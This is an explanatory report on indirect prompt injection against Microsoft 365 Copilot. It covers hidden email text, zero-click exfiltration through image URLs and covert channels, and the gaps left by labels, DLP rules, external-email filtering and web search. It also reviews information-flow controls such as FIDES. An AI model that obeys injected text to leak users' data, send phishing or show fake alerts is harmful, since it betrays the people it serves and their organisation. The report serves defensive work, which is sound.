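# Data governance controls as a limit on prompt-injection damage in Microsoft 365 Copilot

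## How an injected instruction does damage, and what data governance is meant to limit

Microsoft 365 Copilot (Copilot) is Microsoft's workplace assistant, built into Word, Outlook, Teams and the company's other office programs. It answers questions using the emails, files and chats that the signed-in user has permission to open. Each subscribing organisation has its own tenant, a separate area of Microsoft 365 with its own users, data and settings. The language model that writes Copilot's answers has no built-in information about a particular organisation's contracts or salaries, so Copilot first retrieves emails, files or web results and gives them to the model, a step Microsoft calls grounding.

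Some of that material comes from strangers, which makes indirect prompt injection possible. In this attack, someone plants text in an email, file or web page that the assistant mistakes for instructions. (In direct prompt injection, the attacker types to the assistant.) Simon Willison (2025), the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that the user's question and the retrieved email reach the model as a single sequence of tokens, or word fragments, and the model cannot reliably rank instructions by where they came from. Developers can tell the model to ignore commands inside documents, which makes an attack less likely to succeed. But Willison wrote in June 2025 that nobody knew how to prevent the attack with complete reliability, and the Copilot flaws that researchers have disclosed since then give no reason to think that has changed.

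Microsoft's *Defend against indirect prompt injection attacks* also advises organisations to expect that some attacks will succeed, and to design for it. Customers are responsible for part of that work. Data governance, an organisation's rules for who and what may use its data, is meant to reduce the damage from a successful injection.

### From an email to a leak

A stranger who guesses a project manager's work address can send an email that looks like a newsletter but contains extra text in white on a white background. Microsoft Search indexes the hidden text along with the rest of the email, and Copilot can then draw on it, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Defender for Office 365 Blocks Prompt Injections* (2026). The manager doesn't have to open the email. On 3 December 2026, Vitaly Simonovich (2026) disclosed in *ReLeak* three "zero-click" attacks on Copilot, which require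 no click from the victim. Faisal (2026) reports in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* that the malicious email could remain unread throughout.

Some days later the manager asks Copilot how to apply for parental leave. According to Microsoft's architecture documentation, Copilot first searches for relevant material through Microsoft Graph, the interface through which Microsoft's programs reach a tenant's data, and then sends the question and the results to the model. The attack works only if the stranger's email is among those results. An attacker cannot see the question in advance but can guess at likely ones. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Willison, 2025) describes how the researchers who found EchoLeak, a Copilot flaw from 2025, gave their email several headings on common staff questions and repeated the instructions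 under each.

The model now has the manager's question, perhaps the real leave policy, and the stranger's text. If it follows the stranger's text, it picks out something private from the manager's documents or earlier conversations. The attack must then get that data to someone outside the company who should not have it, which is called exfiltration. Microsoft's Security Response Center (MSRC), which handles reported vulnerabilities, described the usual methods in a post of 29 July 2025, *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks*.

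In the neatest of these methods, the injected text directs the model to include an image in its answer, with the stolen data written into an image address on the attacker's server. The manager's browser requests the image in order to display it, and that request delivers the data. A link works the same way but needs a click. If the assistant can operate other tools, the attacker may be able to use one directly, for example by having it write to a public website. MSRC also includes covert channels, in which an attacker who can observe whether the assistant called a certain tool learns one bit of information from each observation. Stealing a contract this way would be slow, but one bit is enough to answer a yes-or-no question about a merger.

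### The user's access is the outer limit

Microsoft states that Copilot's access to tenant data is "always scoped to the signed-in user's permissions", and the searches used for grounding leave out anything the user could not open. In its security documentation for Copilot, Microsoft says that an attacker who succeeds with a prompt injection is limited to that user's own permissions and data, and it describes this limit as a way to contain the damage. Microsoft repeated the permissions rule when it updated its privacy and security guidance in August 2026, according to Collab365's *Microsoft details what Copilot can access and retain*.

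User permissions limit what an injection can retrieve. An injection that reaches an intern cannot fetch the board minutes if the intern has no access to them. But an attacker who started with no access gains that of an employee. The damage depends on which employee is affected and how carefully the company has shared its files. Most people can open far more files than they ever do, because a colleague once shared a folder with the whole company or because nobody removed their access after a project ended. This excess access did little harm when people could find such files only by chance, but Copilot searches all of them for every question. Microsoft warns that overshared content can increase risk.

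Shared mailboxes are a particular risk. Office 365 for IT Pros points out that Copilot can read any shared mailbox to which the user has delegate access, and that many of these receive mail from outside. An address such as accounts@ or info@ therefore gives an attacker more to steal and another place to plant instructions that can affect anyone with access to it.

### Microsoft's defences, and where governance fits

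MSRC groups its defences by whether they prevent an injection, detect one, or limit its impact. It also distinguishes deterministic defences, which guarantee that a given attack fails whatever the model does, from probabilistic ones, which only make an attack less likely to succeed. MSRC prefers deterministic defences where it can get them, but acknowledges that deterministic detection of injected text is still an open research problem.

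Its measures for the first two stages are all probabilistic:

- Prompt hardening means writing the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, so as to leave less room for injected commands.
- Spotlighting marks outside text, by putting random delimiters around it, adding a special character throughout it or encoding it, and directs the model to obey nothing inside the marked part.
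- Prompt Shields is a classifier, trained on known injection techniques in several languages, that checks text before it can influence the answer.

Microsoft has since added an earlier filter to Defender for Office 365, its email security product. The filter scans messages for injected instructions before delivery and quarantines suspect ones as phishing. Office 365 for IT Pros wrote in August 2026 that the filter was in public preview, with general release due in early September, and that it is on by default for tenants with the more expensive Plan 2 licence.

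The reliability of such filters is disputed. Willison is deeply suspicious of products that advertise catching 95% of attacks, which is a failing grade in web security. An attacker can reword and resend a message with little effort, and needs only one to get through. ReLeak supports this concern for Copilot, since Faisal reports that Microsoft's injection defences failed to block any of the three attacks.

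MSRC does not claim otherwise. It writes that its approach does not depend on blocking every injection, and that it designs its systems so that when some succeed, "this will not lead to security impacts for customers". Data governance is the first measure it names towards that end. The argument starts from the observation that these attacks rely on the assistant having the same access as the user. Fine-grained permissions and access controls can break that link, and MSRC calls this a deterministic mitigation. For Copilot it offers two specifics. Customers can use sensitivity labels and Microsoft Purview to get "fine-grained control over which data is used", and they can stop Copilot from summarising labelled files that a data loss prevention policy identifies. (Purview is Microsoft's set of tools for classifying, protecting and auditing data. A sensitivity label is a tag such as "Confidential"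 on a file or email, which can also carry encryption and usage rights. A data loss prevention, or DLP, policy is an administrator's rule that blocks an action when content meets a condition.)

That is all MSRC says about them, and it covers less than it may seem to. Both sentences describe what a customer can do, so an organisation that has configured nothing has only the ordinary permissions. The second is about summarising labelled files, and leaves open what happens to unlabelled files or emails. If Copilot cannot retrieve a document, no injection can extract it, however the injection is worded. This is valuable protection, but it does not extend to anything Copilot can still read.

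MSRC compares its approach with exploit mitigations in ordinary software. Programs written in languages such as C often contain memory-safety bugs, errors that let an attacker overwrite parts of the computer's memory. Developers never find all of them, so operating systems and compilers add protections that make the bugs harder to exploit. Data execution prevention (DEP) stops the processor from running code stored in memory meant for data. Address space layout randomisation (ASLR) randomises where a program's parts sit in memory, so an attacker has to guess their locations. The bug remains, but attackers can use it to take control of the machine less often, or not at all.

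The comparison is fair as a statement of attitude, but it fits data governance less well than it fits the other measures in the post. DEP protects memory without anyone first deciding which parts are valuable, whereas a label protects a file only after a person or an automatic rule has applied it. DEP is also meant to stop the exploit outright, while a label lets the attack run and reduces what it can take, so an injection that steals unlabelled correspondence is still a successful exploit.

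MSRC describes two further measures besides governance. The first is to block known exfiltration routes. After the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported that injected text could leak data through images, Microsoft closed that route deterministically and took similar steps against others, such as certain untrusted links. Blocking known routes leaves unknown ones open, and ReLeak got data out through three that Microsoft had not yet closed. Faisal reports that Microsoft has now patched all three, and that the researchers know of no affected customers.

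The second measure is consent. In MSRC's example, Copilot in Outlook can draft an email, but the user has to approve the text and press send. Microsoft's security documentation extends the principle to privileged actions in general and to any action that could alter content or send it out. Consent works only for actions that pause for approval, so it does not stop the browser from loading an image automatically.

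### The lethal trifecta as a test

Under Willison's "lethal trifecta", an assistant is open to data theft when it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. Removing any one of these prevents the theft. Copilot has all three more or less by design, since its purpose is to read the user's work, anyone can send the user an email, and its features keep opening new ways for data to leave. A quick way to judge any setting an administrator might turn on is therefore to ask which of the three it removes.

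Permissions, labels and DLP policies restrict which private data Copilot can use. Rules that keep outside email away from Copilot limit its exposure to untrusted content, and blocking images and links limits the ways for data to leave. Prompt Shields and the other filters don't remove any of these three elements, but they help by making it less likely that hostile text reaches the model or influences it.

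Willison notes that vendors have usually responded to reported attacks by blocking the route through which data leaves. For Copilot, Microsoft makes those fixes on its own servers, and customers can do little to speed them up. Administrators have more control over private data and untrusted content. The test needs some care when applied to private data, because it treats each ingredient as present or absent. No organisation will remove all private data from an assistant it bought to work with private data. In practice, governance removes some of it, and an attacker can still steal the rest.

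### Harms that a limit on reading does not prevent

Governance most directly addresses data theft, but injected text can also make the assistant do things the user never asked for. MSRC gives the example of an assistant that sends phishing links to the user's colleagues. The attacker needs no confidential file, and the messages pass the standard checks for forged senders because they come from the user's real account. When MSRC wrote its post, the user still had to send what Copilot drafted in its example. By mid-2026, Microsoft's security blog was describing a Copilot that can draft and send email, create documents and update calendar entries, so more now depends on the approval step. The same blog post recommends "least agency, not just least privilege", because an assistant with few permissions can still do harm if it may act without asking.

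An injected instruction can also make Copilot give misleading answers. Permiso, a security company, found in its own tests that text added to an email could make Copilot's summary of it display a highly believable security alert. A warning that might look suspicious in a stranger's email is more convincing in a panel that the employee associates with Microsoft, and Permiso treats the result as a new form of phishing. Businesses have tried a milder form of manipulation. Microsoft (2026) identified more than 50 distinct prompts that 31 companies had hidden behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on the web to try to make assistants remember a company as a trusted source or recommend it first. These prompts reach the assistant when the user clicks a link, and are meant to bias its later advice on subjects including health and finance.

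MSRC counts an injection as a vulnerability only when it has a security impact, such as exfiltration or an unintended action, and notes that text often influences an answer without any such impact. This criterion is sensible for deciding which bugs to fix, but it may exclude false answers that are expensive for a company. An attacker can cause a false answer without access to private data or a way to send it out, as long as untrusted text reaches the model. Even if an organisation barred Copilot from every confidential file it owns, a line planted in an email could still lead Copilot to tell an accounts clerk that a supplier has changed its bank details.

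## Restricting which company data Copilot can read

An administrator can limit the data a successful injection can expose by cutting excess permissions and hiding sensitive sites from Copilot's search. They can also label files and emails, encrypt the ones that need it, and write a DLP rule that keeps the content of items with chosen labels out of Copilot's answers.

This order makes sense because each step leaves less for the next one to do. But a company that already uses Copilot may not want to wait for a permissions review. In its deployment guide, Microsoft recommends first hiding sites and adding a DLP rule as temporary protection, then repairing the permissions and removing both measures. It later recommends the DLP rule again as a permanent measure for files that Copilot should never use.

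### Cutting excess permissions

Companies on Microsoft 365 keep team files in SharePoint sites and each employee's own files in OneDrive. Microsoft provides two reports for finding overshared files. Data risk assessments in Purview list overshared sites that contain sensitive data. The Content Management Assessment in SharePoint Advanced Management, a set of tools included with Copilot licences, lists sites with very large audiences, no owner or no recent activity. The owners of the riskiest sites then review who has access, remove people and groups that don't need it, and replace company-wide links with links for named people.

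To stop the problem from recurring, Microsoft recommends restricting company-wide links across the tenant and applying Restricted Access Control to business-critical sites from the start. Restricted Access Control limits a site to chosen groups, even if other people have permission to open its files. When Microsoft tried it on 18 May 2026, Copilot could not summarise a file for a user outside the allowed groups.

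Removing an employee's permission to a file protects it more firmly than any later step, because Copilot can then no longer read the file for that employee in any app, whatever its format or label. The employee loses access too. That matters little for an old project folder, but a payroll officer has to read salaries, so Copilot can read them on the officer's behalf. The later steps are for data that an employee needs but Copilot may not need.

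### Hiding sensitive sites

Restricted Content Discovery leaves a SharePoint site's files out of the search results that Copilot receives. If Copilot can't find the files, it can't use them in an answer, according to Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Restricted Content Discovery Gets a Makeover* (2026). The setting is off by default. To turn it on, an administrator selects the site from the list of active sites in the SharePoint admin center and switches on "Restrict content from Microsoft 365 Copilot" in its Settings tab. The PowerShell equivalent sets `RestrictContentOrgWideSearch` to true.

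The setting does not take effect immediately. According to Microsoft's *Restrict discovery of SharePoint sites and content*, a site with more than 500,000 items can take over a week to disappear from search and Copilot. The setting also cannot cover OneDrive. It does not change permissions, so an employee with access can still open a file on a hidden site, and Copilot in Word can still summarise the file while it is open.

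Until the summer of 2026, a larger gap let Copilot find files on a hidden site if the user had recently viewed, edited or shared them, and Microsoft's May test showed this happening. Microsoft (2026) scheduled a change for late July to late September that closes the gap automatically. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros does not expect the change to have a dramatic effect, which is probably right for everyday oversharing. The gap seems more serious for prompt injection, because the files someone opened this week belong to current projects and may be the ones most worth stealing. An administrator can check whether the change has taken effect by opening a file on a hidden site, closing it, and asking Copilot about it.

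Microsoft warns that hiding too many sites from Copilot leads to inaccurate or incomplete results, because Copilot has less material to draw on. The 2026 change also removes the Copilot buttons from hidden sites. The setting therefore suits a few sites, such as one for board papers, better than a whole company's files.

### What a label does on its own

A sensitivity label without encryption does not stop Copilot from reading a file. The label displays its name and perhaps a header or footer, and Copilot can copy the label to new documents it creates from the file. According to Bertram (2026) in *Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP*, rollouts fail when a file is labeled "Highly Confidential" but no rule for Copilot refers to that label.

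Labelling files is still worthwhile because the DLP rule depends on it. Employees can apply labels by hand, and administrators can set defaults or have Purview label files automatically based on their content. According to Hoitingh's *Things to Know About Microsoft Purview* (2026), automatic labelling in SharePoint and OneDrive is currently limited to 500,000 files per tenant per day. At that rate, a company with 20 million files to label would need 40 days.

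A company may have labelled less of its data than it thinks. Microsoft explains that files do not inherit the label of the site or team that contains them, so marking a team "Confidential" labels none of its documents. Copilot also doesn't recognise labels that protect Teams meetings and chats, or labels from other organisations. A contract that a client marked "Confidential" in its own tenant would therefore probably count as unlabelled.

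### Adding encryption and usage rights

When a label encrypts a file, Copilot can return its content only if the user has both the VIEW usage right, which allows opening the file, and the EXTRACT usage right, which allows copying text from it. If the user has only VIEW, Copilot can link to the file but won't summarise it.

Encryption alone is therefore not enough. The Purview portal's default permission level, Editor, includes EXTRACT, and in Microsoft's May test Copilot read an encrypted file that the user was allowed to open. Encryption would still protect the file if someone stole the file itself, but it does not protect text that Copilot has already read and an injection has sent out in a web address.

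To block Copilot from a file, the administrator must set custom permissions that omit EXTRACT. Employees then cannot copy text from the file in any app, which is a heavy restriction when several people are editing it. Double Key Encryption is stricter. The company holds one of two keys, so Microsoft cannot decrypt the file and Copilot cannot use it at all, but the company has to run its own key service.

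There are exceptions even when the label leaves out EXTRACT:

- The person who encrypts a file always keeps every right to it. If an injection reaches a finance director, Copilot can still read the documents that the director encrypted.
- If someone applies encryption separately from the label, Copilot Chat can return the text even where that encryption withholds EXTRACT.
- Copilot in the Edge browser can use encrypted content from the active tab without the EXTRACT right, unless the company also uses DLP in Edge.

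Bertram describes another label setting, `BlockContentAnalysisServices`, which stops Copilot from using a file's content in Word, Excel, PowerPoint and Outlook, but not in Copilot Chat or Teams. The setting also disables text prediction and some of Purview's prompts to employees.

### Creating the DLP rule

A DLP rule can stop Copilot from processing anything with a given label, whether or not it is encrypted. People can still open, copy and edit the labeled files, so the rule is the most practical control for sensitive documents in daily use.

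| Protection on the file | Can Copilot use the text? | What employees lose |
|---|---|---|
| Label only | Yes | Nothing |
| Label with encryption, user has EXTRACT | Yes | Nothing, if they have full editing rights |
| Label with encryption, user lacks EXTRACT | No, with the exceptions above | Copying text, in every app |
| Double Key Encryption | No | Copilot's help; the company must run a key service |
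| Label named in a DLP rule | No, where the rule applies | Copilot's help with that file |

In the Purview portal, the administrator creates a DLP policy from the Custom template and selects the Copilot location, which disables all other locations for that policy. The administrator then adds a rule with the condition "Content contains > Sensitivity labels", selects the labels to exclude, and chooses the action that prevents Copilot from processing content. Simulation mode shows what the policy would block before it takes effect. Microsoft advises using a role with few permissions, such as Purview Data Security AI Admin, which can edit these policies but cannot read employees' prompts. The company also needs an E5-level licence or a suitable add-on. According to Bertram, a tenant with Copilot on the cheaper E3 licence cannot run this rule.

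Microsoft introduced the rule in November 2024 and has widened it several times. Microsoft's *Data Loss Prevention* (2024) says the first preview covered only Copilot's chat and had no alerts or simulation. In April 2025, Microsoft's *Data Loss Prevention* (2025) announced an extension to Word, Excel and PowerPoint, and in June Microsoft announced another to emails. General release began later that month, with alerts and simulation, but Microsoft left the rule off by default. Hoitingh reports that by November 2026 the same policy location also covered Cowork, the part of Copilot that carries out long tasks across several apps.

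### What the rule covers

In Microsoft's May test, Copilot refused to process a labelled file that a DLP policy blocked, both with and without encryption. The testers asked Copilot directly to summarise a particular file and made no attempt to trick it. The result shows that the rule works under normal conditions, for SharePoint files. For other content, its coverage as of December 2026 is uneven:

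- **File types:** The rule covers files of the types that support sensitivity labels.
- **Emails:** It covers labelled emails sent on or after 1 January 2025. Copilot can still read older ones, whatever their label, unless encryption or permissions prevent it.
- **Calendar invites:** The rule does not cover them. An agenda for a confidential meeting stays readable even if the invite has a blocked label.
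- **Storage:** Microsoft's documentation from April 2026 limits the rule to SharePoint and OneDrive. Microsoft's *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files* (2026) extends it to Word, Excel and PowerPoint files anywhere, including on the user's own computer. The Office app now reads the label from the file itself, where previously a Microsoft service had to look it up online. Microsoft expected to finish this rollout by the end of June 2026.
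- **Uploaded files:** DLP does not scan files that a user uploads into a prompt. Hoitingh (2026), in *Microsoft Purview Ignite 2026*, reports that this was still so on 1 December and also applied to linked files. Microsoft has announced scanning for attachments, with most of the new features due in preview in January 2027.
- **Teams channels:** The rule does not stop Channel Agent, a separate assistant in Teams, from summarising labelled files.

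Microsoft says that a policy change can take up to four hours to reach Copilot, but it may take longer. In *Why Some DLP Policies Need Days to Start Working*, Redmond (2026) describes long delays in tests of new DLP features, including a rule to stop Copilot from using external email. An administrator should test a new rule the next day and again a few days later before relying on it.

Even when the rule works, a blocked file can appear among the citations under an answer. Copilot leaves out the content, but the user may see the title and a link. This does little harm if the user could open the file anyway. But if an attack managed to extract the citations, an outsider would learn most of what matters from a title like "Closure of the Leeds office, draft 3". Neutral file names are an easy precaution for the most sensitive projects.

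### How much remains exposed

Suppose an employee can reach 10,000 files and emails, of which 500 are sensitive, and 400 of the sensitive ones carry a label that the DLP rule blocks. If the rule works perfectly and blocks nothing else, Copilot can still read 9,600 items, including 100 sensitive ones.

The general formula is:

sensitive items left = S × (1 − c × e)

S is the number of sensitive items the user can reach, c is the share of them that carry a blocked label, and e is the share of those on which the rule is enforced. In the example, 500 × (1 − 0.8 × 1) = 100. If a tenth of the labelled items are old emails that the rule does not cover, e falls to 0.9 and the result is 500 × (1 − 0.72) = 140.

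Because c and e multiply in the formula, adding a percentage point to the lower one does more good. A company that has labelled 40% of its sensitive files should label more of them before it works on calendar invites. Cutting permissions reduces S. If the employee in the example didn't need half of the sensitive items, and the labels were spread evenly, removing access to that half would reduce the remainder from 100 to 50 without any new labels.

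A default label may not raise c at all. If Purview marks every new document "Internal" and the rule blocks only "Highly Confidential" files, the company can report that it has labelled all its files while Copilot can still read most of the sensitive ones.

MSRC's word "deterministic" is fair for a single blocked file, because Copilot never reads the text. But the guarantee holds only if the file has the right label, the rule covers that kind of content, and Microsoft's software enforces the rule correctly, which it failed to do in one case in 2026. For a whole company's data, the guarantee applies only to the share c × e.

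The remaining risk may also be larger than the risk calculated from the formula, because an attacker does not pick files at random. If injected text can make Copilot search for "password" or "redundancy", the search may lead directly to the 100 sensitive items among the 9,600. Blocking 80% of the sensitive items could then reduce the chance of a damaging leak by much less than 80%.

### The cost to ordinary work

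In the example, the employee also loses Copilot's help with the 400 blocked items. If they ask for a summary of a blocked contract, they get a message that Copilot left out relevant content because of company policy, and they have to read the contract themselves. Redmond (2026) reports in *DLP for Copilot Adds Custom Access Messages* that companies can now choose where the link in this message leads, such as a page that explains the restriction. That may reduce calls to the helpdesk.

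Blocking more labels makes this worse and can also weaken the protection. If Copilot cannot use "Confidential" files, employees have a reason to choose a lower label, which reduces c. They may also upload the file into the prompt, where DLP does not scan it, or use another AI tool. In Microsoft's May test, ChatGPT Enterprise, Gemini Enterprise and Claude Enterprise all read a labelled file that the DLP rule had blocked in Copilot. Microsoft ran that comparison to argue for its own product, but the result is to be expected because the rule applies only to Copilot.

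A company can sensibly start by blocking the one or two labels that cover the files that would do the most damage if leaked, and leaving the rest available. A legal team may need Copilot for confidential contracts every day, while a sales team that receives hundreds of emails from strangers may rarely need it for them. Administrative units, which divide a tenant by region or department, would let a company set a different policy for each one. Hoitingh listed this option as generally available in November 2026 but described it as still in preview on 1 December, so an administrator should check whether it has reached their tenant.

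### Sensitive content without a label

The DLP rule for labels does not cover the 100 unlabelled items in the example. Purview can detect some of them through sensitive information types, which are patterns in text such as a payment card number. As of December 2026, detecting a file this way does not stop Copilot from reading it. In Microsoft's May test, Copilot read an unlabelled file that contained sensitive information types.

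Microsoft plans to change this. Hoitingh reports that it announced "content-based grounding protection" at its annual Ignite conference in November 2026, and expects the feature to make companies less dependent on labelling everything. Windows Forum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails from Cowork* (2026) describes a rule that would keep sensitive files and emails out of Cowork's answers if Purview had already classified them. It lists January 2027 as the estimated date for both preview and general release. The description concerns Cowork, so Copilot Chat may not get the same protection on the same date.

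The new rule would block an unlabelled file only if Purview had already classified it and found a pattern the company had chosen. That should work well for card and passport numbers. A company can also define its own patterns, such as the code name of a merger. But an email that says "we'll let the Leeds team go in March" contains no number or code name to match, so Copilot could still read it.

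## Restricting outside content and web searches

An administrator can also use a DLP rule to exclude external email from grounding. This limits the untrusted content that reaches Copilot, the second part of Willison's lethal trifecta.

### How the external-email rule works

The rule checks only the sender's domain, the part of the address after the @. According to Microsoft's documentation, it compares this with the tenant's accepted domains, which are the ones the company uses for its own email. If the domain is not among them, Copilot can't summarise the email, cite it or use it in an answer. Employees can still receive and read the email.

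The rule does not inspect the message body, so an attacker cannot get past it by rewording an injection, which might work against Defender's email filter. But the rule also excludes harmless emails from strangers.

Administrators set up this rule the same way as the label rule, but choose the condition "Email is received from > External users". The rule is off by default. According to Microsoft's *DLP to restrict processing external emails in M365 Copilot and Copilot Chat* (2026), the preview began in June 2026. In November Microsoft postponed general availability from January 2027 to June 2027, so until then companies that want this protection have to use the preview.

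The rule also covers email that arrived before the administrator turned it on. Office 365 for IT Pros' *DLP Prevents Microsoft 365 Copilot from Processing External Email* describes a test in which Copilot could no longer find a message from Google that was still in the inbox. This is useful because an attacker may have planted an email months earlier. Employees may also get different answers to the same question after the change, so the helpdesk should know its date.

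### Choosing which employees to cover

How much the rule limits Copilot's usefulness depends on the task. If an account manager asks what a customer wants changed in a contract, Copilot answers from colleagues' emails and internal files, and may miss the customer's latest message. As with a blocked file, the account manager gets a notice and has to find the email without Copilot's help.

Microsoft's documentation describes no way to exempt a trusted partner's domain. Microsoft lets a group of companies link their tenants as a "multi-tenant organisation", but Office 365 for IT Pros found that the rule still treats email between those tenants as external. For a group that shares a finance department across several tenants, that could block Copilot from using much of the email it is supposed to help with.

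A company can reduce this drawback by applying the policy only to likely targets. Office 365 for IT Pros suggests executives, whose accounts can access a lot of sensitive data. But an attacker can email anyone, and can still use an employee outside the policy to reach everything that employee can read. It may make more sense to start with people who have access to sensitive files and rarely need Copilot's help with outside email, such as payroll staff. A sales team would come last, although it receives the most email from strangers.

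Sources disagree on how to apply the rule to only some employees. Office 365 for IT Pros recommends an administrative unit, but Microsoft's documentation says the Copilot location does not support administrative units. Hoitingh reported in November that it does, so the documentation may predate that support. Asböck's *Restrict processing of external emails in Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat* describes choosing the covered users in the policy itself, which may be enough for a small group. An administrator should test the policy with one covered account, one uncovered account and a shared mailbox, because the documentation does not mention shared mailboxes.

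### Routes the rule leaves open

With the rule on, Copilot still uses SharePoint, OneDrive and internal email, which Microsoft calls trusted internal sources. But a file stored inside the company can contain text from someone outside it. The table separates what Microsoft has documented from what seems to follow from it.

| Route | Documented | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Shared documents | Copilot still uses files in SharePoint and OneDrive | A supplier's file can carry an injection, as can an attachment that an employee saves from an excluded email |
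| Web pages | Copilot uses web search results in its answers when search is on | A hostile page among the results can carry instructions |
| Links that carry a prompt | Companies have used such links to influence assistants | The rule does not stop them, because the prompt arrives through a click |
| Email from a compromised colleague | The rule checks only the sender's domain | The email counts as internal |
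| Replies and forwards | The rule checks only the sender's domain | A colleague's reply can bring in the stranger's text that it quotes |
| Forged internal senders | The rule checks only the sender's domain | A forgery may count as internal if the company's email checks let it through |
| Meeting invitations and Teams chats from outside | Microsoft describes the rule only for email | Copilot may still read them |

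Replies and forwards may be the most common of these, because they need no mistake by the employee and no further effort by the attacker. When someone in accounts forwards a supplier's email to a colleague, the quoted text now comes from an internal address. The employee may never see an instruction hidden in it in white text.

Administrators can turn off web search with a separate policy, "Allow web search in Copilot", which they can apply to chosen users or groups. One option turns off web search in Copilot's Work mode, which uses company data, but leaves it on in Web mode. This keeps web results away from private data while still letting employees search the web. If nobody configures the policy, web search is normally on, except in tenants on Microsoft's US government cloud.

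### Rules for sensitive information in prompts

Two other DLP rules check employees' Copilot prompts for sensitive information types, such as payment card numbers. The stricter one blocks the whole prompt, so Copilot gives no answer and searches neither company data nor the web. Microsoft began previewing it in November 2025 and planned general availability from late March 2026 (Microsoft, 2025). The other rule blocks only the web search, and Copilot can still answer from company data. Microsoft's *DLP to safeguard sensitive data from external web search* (2026) gives late June 2026 as the planned end of that rule's general release. An administrator must set up each rule before it blocks anything.

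These rules can prevent mistakes by employees. In Microsoft's example, a company defines a merger's code name as a sensitive information type, so Copilot refuses any prompt containing it. A company that only wants to keep the name out of web searches can use the second rule instead.

Both rules are much less useful against prompt injection. According to the documentation, they detect sensitive information in "text entered directly into a Copilot prompt". In the earlier example, a manager asks how to apply for parental leave. The question contains no bank details, so both rules let it through. Copilot then retrieves the attacker's email, which contains instructions to find the payroll file and put the account numbers in a link. Because those numbers come from the file, neither rule, as documented, checks them.

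Web searches have the same gap. Copilot normally writes its own short query for Bing, Microsoft's search engine, rather than sending the employee's whole question. Microsoft says this query may draw on a document that the employee has open or names in the prompt. In Microsoft's example, an employee asks Copilot to summarise an internal strategy document and check whether another company has announced a similar approach. Copilot identifies "clean energy policy" as a theme of the document and includes it in the query. A rule that checks only the employee's typed text would miss a confidential detail that Copilot took from the document.

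That would not necessarily give the detail to an attacker, who would still need some way to see the query. Bing receives the query without the user's or tenant's identity. Turning off web search prevents the query. Where search stays on, administrators can look up the exact queries in Copilot's audit records. They can use a document containing a fake card number to test whether the rule checks more than Microsoft has documented.

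### Controlling what an agent does with data

The DLP rules either let Copilot use an item or exclude it completely. The external-email rule, for example, stops a customer's email from making Copilot send a contract to a stranger, but it also stops an employee from using Copilot for a harmless summary of that email.

Information-flow control can allow the summary and block the dangerous action. It attaches labels, which are different from Purview's sensitivity labels, to all the data an AI agent reads. An integrity label records whether the data is trusted, and a confidentiality label records who may read it. When the agent combines data, the result is untrusted if any source was untrusted, and only people who could read every source may read it.

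Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives an example with three colleagues. Alex asks an agent to deal with unanswered emails. One, from Priya, contains early sales figures, and another, from Marco, asks about sales. Alex and Priya may read the first email, and Alex and Marco the second. After reading both, the agent writes a reply whose permitted readers are:

{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

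The agent therefore cannot send the reply to Marco without asking Alex first. This example involves no attack, but the same check would limit an injection designed to obtain the figures.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system built at Microsoft that enforces two main policies. The first allows a consequential action, such as sending an email, only if untrusted data did not influence the decision to take it. The second allows data to go only to people who already have permission to read it. Ordinary software checks these policies before each action, so enforcement does not depend on whether the model notices the attack.

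A strict version of this would soon make an agent useless, because reading one external email would make everything afterwards untrusted. FIDES avoids the problem by hiding untrusted text from the model that plans the work. The planning model receives only a placeholder, such as "email 1 body", which it can pass to other tools. If the task requires reading the text, FIDES gives it to a second model that has no tools and so cannot take actions.

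Suppose an employee asks for a summary of recent emails about a project to be sent to their manager. One email contains a hidden instruction to send the top message in the mailbox to an outside address.

The external-email rule stops the attack if the malicious email came from a stranger, because Copilot never reads it. But the rule also keeps genuine progress reports from an outside contractor out of the summary. If the email came from a colleague's hacked account, Copilot can read it and the rule doesn't help. The company then depends on the model not following the instruction or the employee refusing to approve the message.

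With FIDES, the second model reads all the emails, including the contractor's, and writes the summary. The planning model then sends the summary to the manager without reading the emails. The first policy allows this because the employee chose the action and the recipient. The hidden instruction reaches only the second model, which cannot send email. If the planning model opens the emails, the first policy stops it from sending anything afterwards, including the legitimate summary.

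The malicious email could still make the second model write a false or empty summary. FIDES also protects against the hacked colleague's email only if it labels that email as untrusted, so a company that trusted all internal email would lose that protection.

### How well FIDES worked

In their May 2025 paper, Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments, and 36 tasks that an attacker tries to make the agent carry out. An ordinary agent running OpenAI's GPT-4o with no policy checks allowed 152 successful injections. With the checks on, neither that agent nor FIDES allowed any, after the researchers excluded cases that the benchmark misjudged or the policies permitted.

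The policy checks therefore stopped the attacks, and hiding the untrusted text helped the agent complete more tasks. With no attack, the ordinary agent completed about 84% of tasks without the checks and 42% with them, averaged equally across the four environments. FIDES completed 50% with the checks on. Its lead over the ordinary agent grew from 8 to 16 percentage points when the researchers used o1, a stronger reasoning model. Both models are old, and current ones would probably complete more.

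Some of the lost tasks are hard to recover with any model. Many of the banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which is the behavior an injection exploits. FIDES blocks many of these tasks because a real bill and a malicious one carry the same label.

One option is to ask the user to approve an action that would otherwise be blocked. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma et al., 2026) argues that earlier comparisons were unfair to systems like FIDES because they counted a blocked action as a failure, but gave the ordinary agent credit for actions that a real product would ask the user to approve. The paper's improved agent is given the policies in advance and can ask the user to vouch for an email once, instead of requesting approval for ten separate actions that follow from it. On AgentDojo, it needed up to 1.9 times fewer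 approvals than FIDES, and completed up to 9% more tasks when no approvals were allowed. People may also read approval requests more carefully when there are fewer of them.

The FIDES guarantee covers direct transfers of data, but not the covert channels that MSRC warned about, in which an attacker learns something from the agent's choice of tools. The paper also treats the agent's answer to the user as harmless, so its policies as tested would not stop an answer from leaking data through an image URL. Microsoft's later article suggests treating links to unapproved sites as public channels, so that the same checks would apply to them.

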